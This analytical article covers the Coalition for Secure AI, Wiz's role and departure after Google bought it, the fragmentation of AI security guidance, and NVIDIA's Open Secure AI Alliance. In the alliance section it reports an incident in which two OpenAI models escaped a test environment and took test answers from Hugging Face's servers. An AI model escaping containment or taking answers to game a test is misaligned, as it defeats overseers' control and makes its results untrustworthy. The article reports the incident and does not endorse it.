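There is no known evidence that organisations using this guidance respond better to attacks. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) listed its publications and working groups, including new ones on zero trust and monitoring data, but gave no results from users. The incident framework proposes dozens of measures of success, such as faster detection and fewer repeat incidents, but reports figures for none of them.

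One of the framework's cases shows that adopting a security framework is not enough. In 2019 an intruder took data on more than 106 million people from the bank Capital One, which had formally adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework. The bank had failed to enforce several of the controls, and it learned of the theft from an outsider even though its logs had recorded the activity. The attack did not involve AI; the intruder exploited a badly configured firewall with excessive access to stored data, the sort of combination Wiz's software looks for.

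CoSAI could test its guidance fairly easily. It already recommends quarterly exercises and drills with measured response times, so members could run the same drill with and without the playbooks and publish the difference in response times.

### Wiz's part and its 2026 claim

Neither paper credits anyone from Wiz, and no named Wiz role in the workstream is known. Josiah Hagen of Trend Micro and Vinay Bansal of Cisco led the workstream, and the other named participants came from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and PayPal. Wiz sponsored the coalition as a whole, and its staff may have joined discussions without being credited.

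Wiz did address the workstream's original question separately, in a 2026 post about a week of product launches. It wrote that frontier models, the most capable AI models, could find and exploit flaws faster than any security team working manually. It added that defenders already had these models, "giving us the first mover advantage". The post represents the company's view rather than Rappaport's personally, and it promotes products that address the danger it describes.

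Wiz made the fuller argument in *Claude Mythos*, about an Anthropic model that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic had given access only to selected organisations, including Microsoft and Google. Wiz estimated that models anyone could run without restrictions would catch up in 12 to 18 months. Once attackers had the same tools, defenders' advantage would be knowing their own systems, such as which server holds customer data. Wiz also expected companies would "never be able to patch fast enough", and advised them to isolate critical systems so that one break-in would not expose everything.

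This fits the charter's premise that defences must grow with models' hacking abilities, and it gives security leaders a rough timetable. CoSAI had given a vaguer one in July 2025, when it reported that people in the industry expected AI-enabled threats from malicious actors within one to two years. Wiz and CoSAI both want organisations to start by finding out what they have.

Independent testing supports a more cautious view of what attackers can do. According to Wiz's *Claude Mythos AI*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, confirmed that Mythos exploited weakly defended systems but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* concludes that basic security measures still work. That seems right within the limits of these tests, but later models may do better.

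The head start may also be shorter than Wiz suggests. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argues that teams had already used earlier models to build AI agents that find vulnerabilities, and that Mythos mainly makes this easier. If so, restricting Mythos never gave defenders exclusive use of this ability. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* forecasts wide access to these capabilities "within months". Wiz's longer estimate covers only models that people can run themselves, so both forecasts could be right, but defenders would be wise to plan for the shorter one.

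Defenders can lose their head start in finding flaws once a fix comes out. Wiz expects attackers to use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the fix changed and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The claim that defenders can move first is therefore most convincing for companies that find and fix flaws in their own software. If a hospital takes three weeks to install someone else's update, attackers may well exploit the flaw first.

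## Wiz's place in the coalition after Google bought it

Wiz was an independent company when it helped found CoSAI. Less than a week after the launch, it turned down a $23 billion offer from Google, preferring to go public. The market for new listings then weakened, talks resumed, and on 18 March 2025 Google announced that it would buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash, its largest acquisition to that point. The European Commission approved the deal without conditions in February 2026, and Google completed it on 11 March.

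Wiz joined Google Cloud but kept its name, and Rappaport stayed on as chief executive. Wiz also kept other senior posts. For example, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (D'Souza and Belfiore, 2026), which discusses what the purchase meant for companies that use several clouds, identifies Anthony Belfiore as Wiz's chief strategy officer.

The purchase put two founding sponsors of CoSAI, each with its own vote on the board, under one owner. Common ownership at the launch would have given Google two of the fourteen votes. By November 2026 the board had 44 organisations, so a second vote would have mattered only in a close decision, and Google doesn't appear to have kept it.

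### The board in 2024 and 2026

In September 2024, the Coalition for Secure AI listed Schindel as Wiz's representative. On 23 November 2026, it listed Amanda Walker, who leads Google's research teams on privacy, safety and security, but nobody for Wiz. The only other founder missing was Chainguard, along with three security companies that had become Premier Sponsors after the launch.

| Organisation | Board, September 2024 | Named as a sponsor, September 2025 | Board, November 2026 |
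|---|---|---|---|
| Google | David LaBianca, co-chair | Yes | Amanda Walker |
| Wiz | Alon Schindel | Yes | Nobody |
| Chainguard | Dustin Kirkland | No | Nobody |
| Palo Alto Networks | Nobody | Yes | Nobody |
| Snyk | Nobody | Yes | Nobody |
| Zscaler | Nobody | Yes | Nobody |
| Meta | Nobody | No | Scott Bratsman |

The 2025 column comes from a press release that OASIS Open issued on 16 September that year, which is the best clue to when Wiz left. The release thanked Wiz among the founding sponsors but omitted Chainguard, so it probably covered only the founders that were still paying. If so, Wiz gave up its seat within the following 14 months. Google completed the purchase roughly in the middle of that period, so the purchase may have caused the change, but the timing doesn't show that it did. Google, Wiz and CoSAI do not appear to have explained the change publicly.

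CoSAI's published summary of its rules doesn't mention whether two companies with the same owner can both have a seat. But IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, and in November 2026 each had its own representative on the board. Unless IBM had a special arrangement, Google could have kept a seat for Wiz if it had been willing to pay for one.

Wiz probably no longer sponsors CoSAI separately. A vacancy for its representative doesn't seem to explain its absence from the list, since the same list includes Cranium, an AI security company, with no person's name beside it. Google may have decided that one fee was enough for both companies, or Wiz may have let its sponsorship lapse for its own reasons.

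Many organisations that Google had not bought also left the coalition. Of the 28 on the board in September 2024, 13 had gone by November 2026, including Mozilla, Logitech and the legal AI company Harvey. Specialist security companies left at an especially high rate. HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Lasso Security, TrojAI and several others had left, and only Trend Micro remained. New security companies had taken their place, including HackerOne, Zenity and Irregular. Wiz's departure was ordinary for a security vendor but unusual for a founding member, since 12 of the 14 founding members remained.

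It is also unclear whether Andre Elizondo still leads the supply-chain workstream. The signing paper of September 2025 is the latest known document to name Elizondo as a lead, and the board list doesn't cover workstreams. The loss of Wiz's seat would not have forced Elizondo out, because contributors don't need a sponsor.

### How much influence Google has

A single company could dominate CoSAI without controlling many votes, by writing the material that everyone else then edits. The clearest example is the risk map that Google donated from its Secure AI Framework in September 2025. The map covers risks, ways to analyse and reduce them, and a common vocabulary for discussing them. CoSAI took over updating and extending it.

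J.R. Rao of IBM, co-chair of the Technical Steering Committee, said in OASIS Open's announcement that the donation would speed up the workstreams, especially the one on governance. Having a finished map saves that group much of the work of classifying risks, but the group also starts from Google's view of which risks exist and how they relate. People rarely change such categories once checklists and software depend on them.

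Buying Wiz gives Google a more direct commercial interest in those categories, since it would now benefit if CoSAI's guidance emphasised the risks that Wiz's software detects. There is no evidence that Google has shaped the map this way. The donation came six months after Google announced the purchase and six months before the deal closed. Google had published the underlying framework in 2023, well before the announcement.

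CoSAI has three safeguards against this kind of dominance, and they are not equally strong:

- Open licences let anyone copy the map, change it and publish the result. Google therefore can't withdraw it or start charging for it. But a rival version would lack CoSAI's name, and most companies would probably use the official one.
- Open participation lets outsiders propose changes. Someone has to pay for their time, however, which favours companies with large security teams. Google employees helped to edit both of the supply-chain papers.
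- One vote per sponsor means that Google can't approve an official publication alone. Amazon and Microsoft, its main rivals in cloud computing, both have seats and every reason to object to guidance that favours Google's products.

The third is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Its weakness is that the board can vote only on what someone has written, so a member that supplies a good first draft will often get most of what it wants. Any company willing to do the work has the same opportunity, and it would be strange to blame Google for contributing heavily when the project depends on contributions.

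Google's formal role in the leadership has, if anything, shrunk. LaBianca had co-chaired the board, but in November 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI named only Omar Santos of Cisco as a co-chair, not Walker. The second post may have been vacant, or the list may have been incomplete. Either way, Google's influence seems to come mainly from its drafting, and buying Wiz added little to it.

### Fragmented guidance two years on

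CoSAI's founders promised to address a fragmented field, and the coalition's membership is now broad enough to make that plausible. Meta, the most important American AI developer missing from the original fourteen, has become a Premier Sponsor, joining Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic in the coalition. The board also includes the Chinese company Huawei, several universities and the health insurer Humana. The members can produce guidance that many companies will recognise if they can agree on it.

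The guidance was still fragmented in 2026. On 18 May, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes widely used security checklists, announced Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC). CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) described "a confusing mix of frameworks and recommendations that often conflict". CoSAI's founders had made almost the same complaint in July 2024.

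CoSAI is one of MOSAIC's eight charter members. The others are CIS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and two separate OWASP projects. MOSAIC plans to start by agreeing on common definitions. It also plans to align existing guidance, publish practical advice and help organisations apply it.

CIS was promoting a remedy, so it had an interest in describing the field as confused. But CoSAI's own paper for defenders supports that description, since it criticised the existing frameworks and then added another set of recommendations for security teams. Bringing together the bodies that write these documents is a sensible response, and NIST's involvement matters because so many organisations already follow its frameworks. A good early test of MOSAIC would be whether it can produce a shared definition of an AI incident, which CoSAI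 had to do without.

MOSAIC's launch shows that CoSAI had not solved the problem by May 2026. CoSAI may still have helped, because the amount of guidance kept growing and might have been harder to reconcile without a body in which the big developers already worked together. There is no obvious way to measure this. Counting publications would make CoSAI look productive even if each new one added to the confusion.

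### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Two months later, on 27 July 2026, CoSAI founding member NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open models and tools for defenders. Much of the alliance's work concerns the harness, the software around a model that lets an AI agent use tools and take actions. CoSAI mostly writes guidance, so the two groups could complement each other.

The alliance also takes a political position that CoSAI does not, opposing blanket restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its case rests partly on an incident a few days before the launch. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Closed AI tools refused to help Hugging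 Face investigate because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

This is a good argument for defenders having at least one capable model that they can run themselves. It is a weaker argument against all restrictions, since a supplier could instead give verified defenders access to a less restricted closed model. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 raised a different difficulty, which is that someone who runs a model on their own computer can remove its safety controls (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*).

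Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent from the launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed his company's absence to concern that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*. Google's reasons are unknown. But Techzine names all three companies as backers of Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that the alliance builds on and that protects important open-source software from AI-driven attacks.

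Wiz was not among the 37 launch partners listed in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), but it joined soon afterwards. By 4 August, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed Wiz's Atlas among members' tools. Atlas coordinates several AI agents to find software flaws and check that the flaws are real. NVIDIA described many of the other tools as open source, but not Atlas, so it is unclear whether Wiz shared any code.

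By late October, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* listed Wiz as a partner but still did not list Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Google had a seat at CoSAI, while Wiz did not. Google's ownership has not stopped Wiz from joining industry groups under its own name, so it is harder to attribute Wiz's absence from CoSAI's board entirely to the purchase.

Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Zscaler were also in the alliance by October. They may have left CoSAI before the alliance existed, so this doesn't show that security companies swapped one group for the other. Organisations could also belong to both, and at least ten on CoSAI's November board did, including Amazon, Cisco, IBM and Microsoft.

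The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026, which made it less dependent on NVIDIA, much as being at OASIS Open gives CoSAI some distance from Google. Its first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is close to CoSAI's work. Organisations would report AI incidents and near misses confidentially, and the alliance would warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations based on them.

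CoSAI's incident framework explains how an organisation should respond to an attack, while SAFE would let organisations learn from attacks on others. SAFE could therefore supply the evidence that CoSAI's guidance lacks from real incidents about which measures work. For that to happen, the two groups would need to classify incidents in the same way. Otherwise, companies would have to describe the same attack twice. NVIDIA, Cisco and Red Hat helped draft SAFE and have seats on CoSAI's board, so they are well placed to prevent this.
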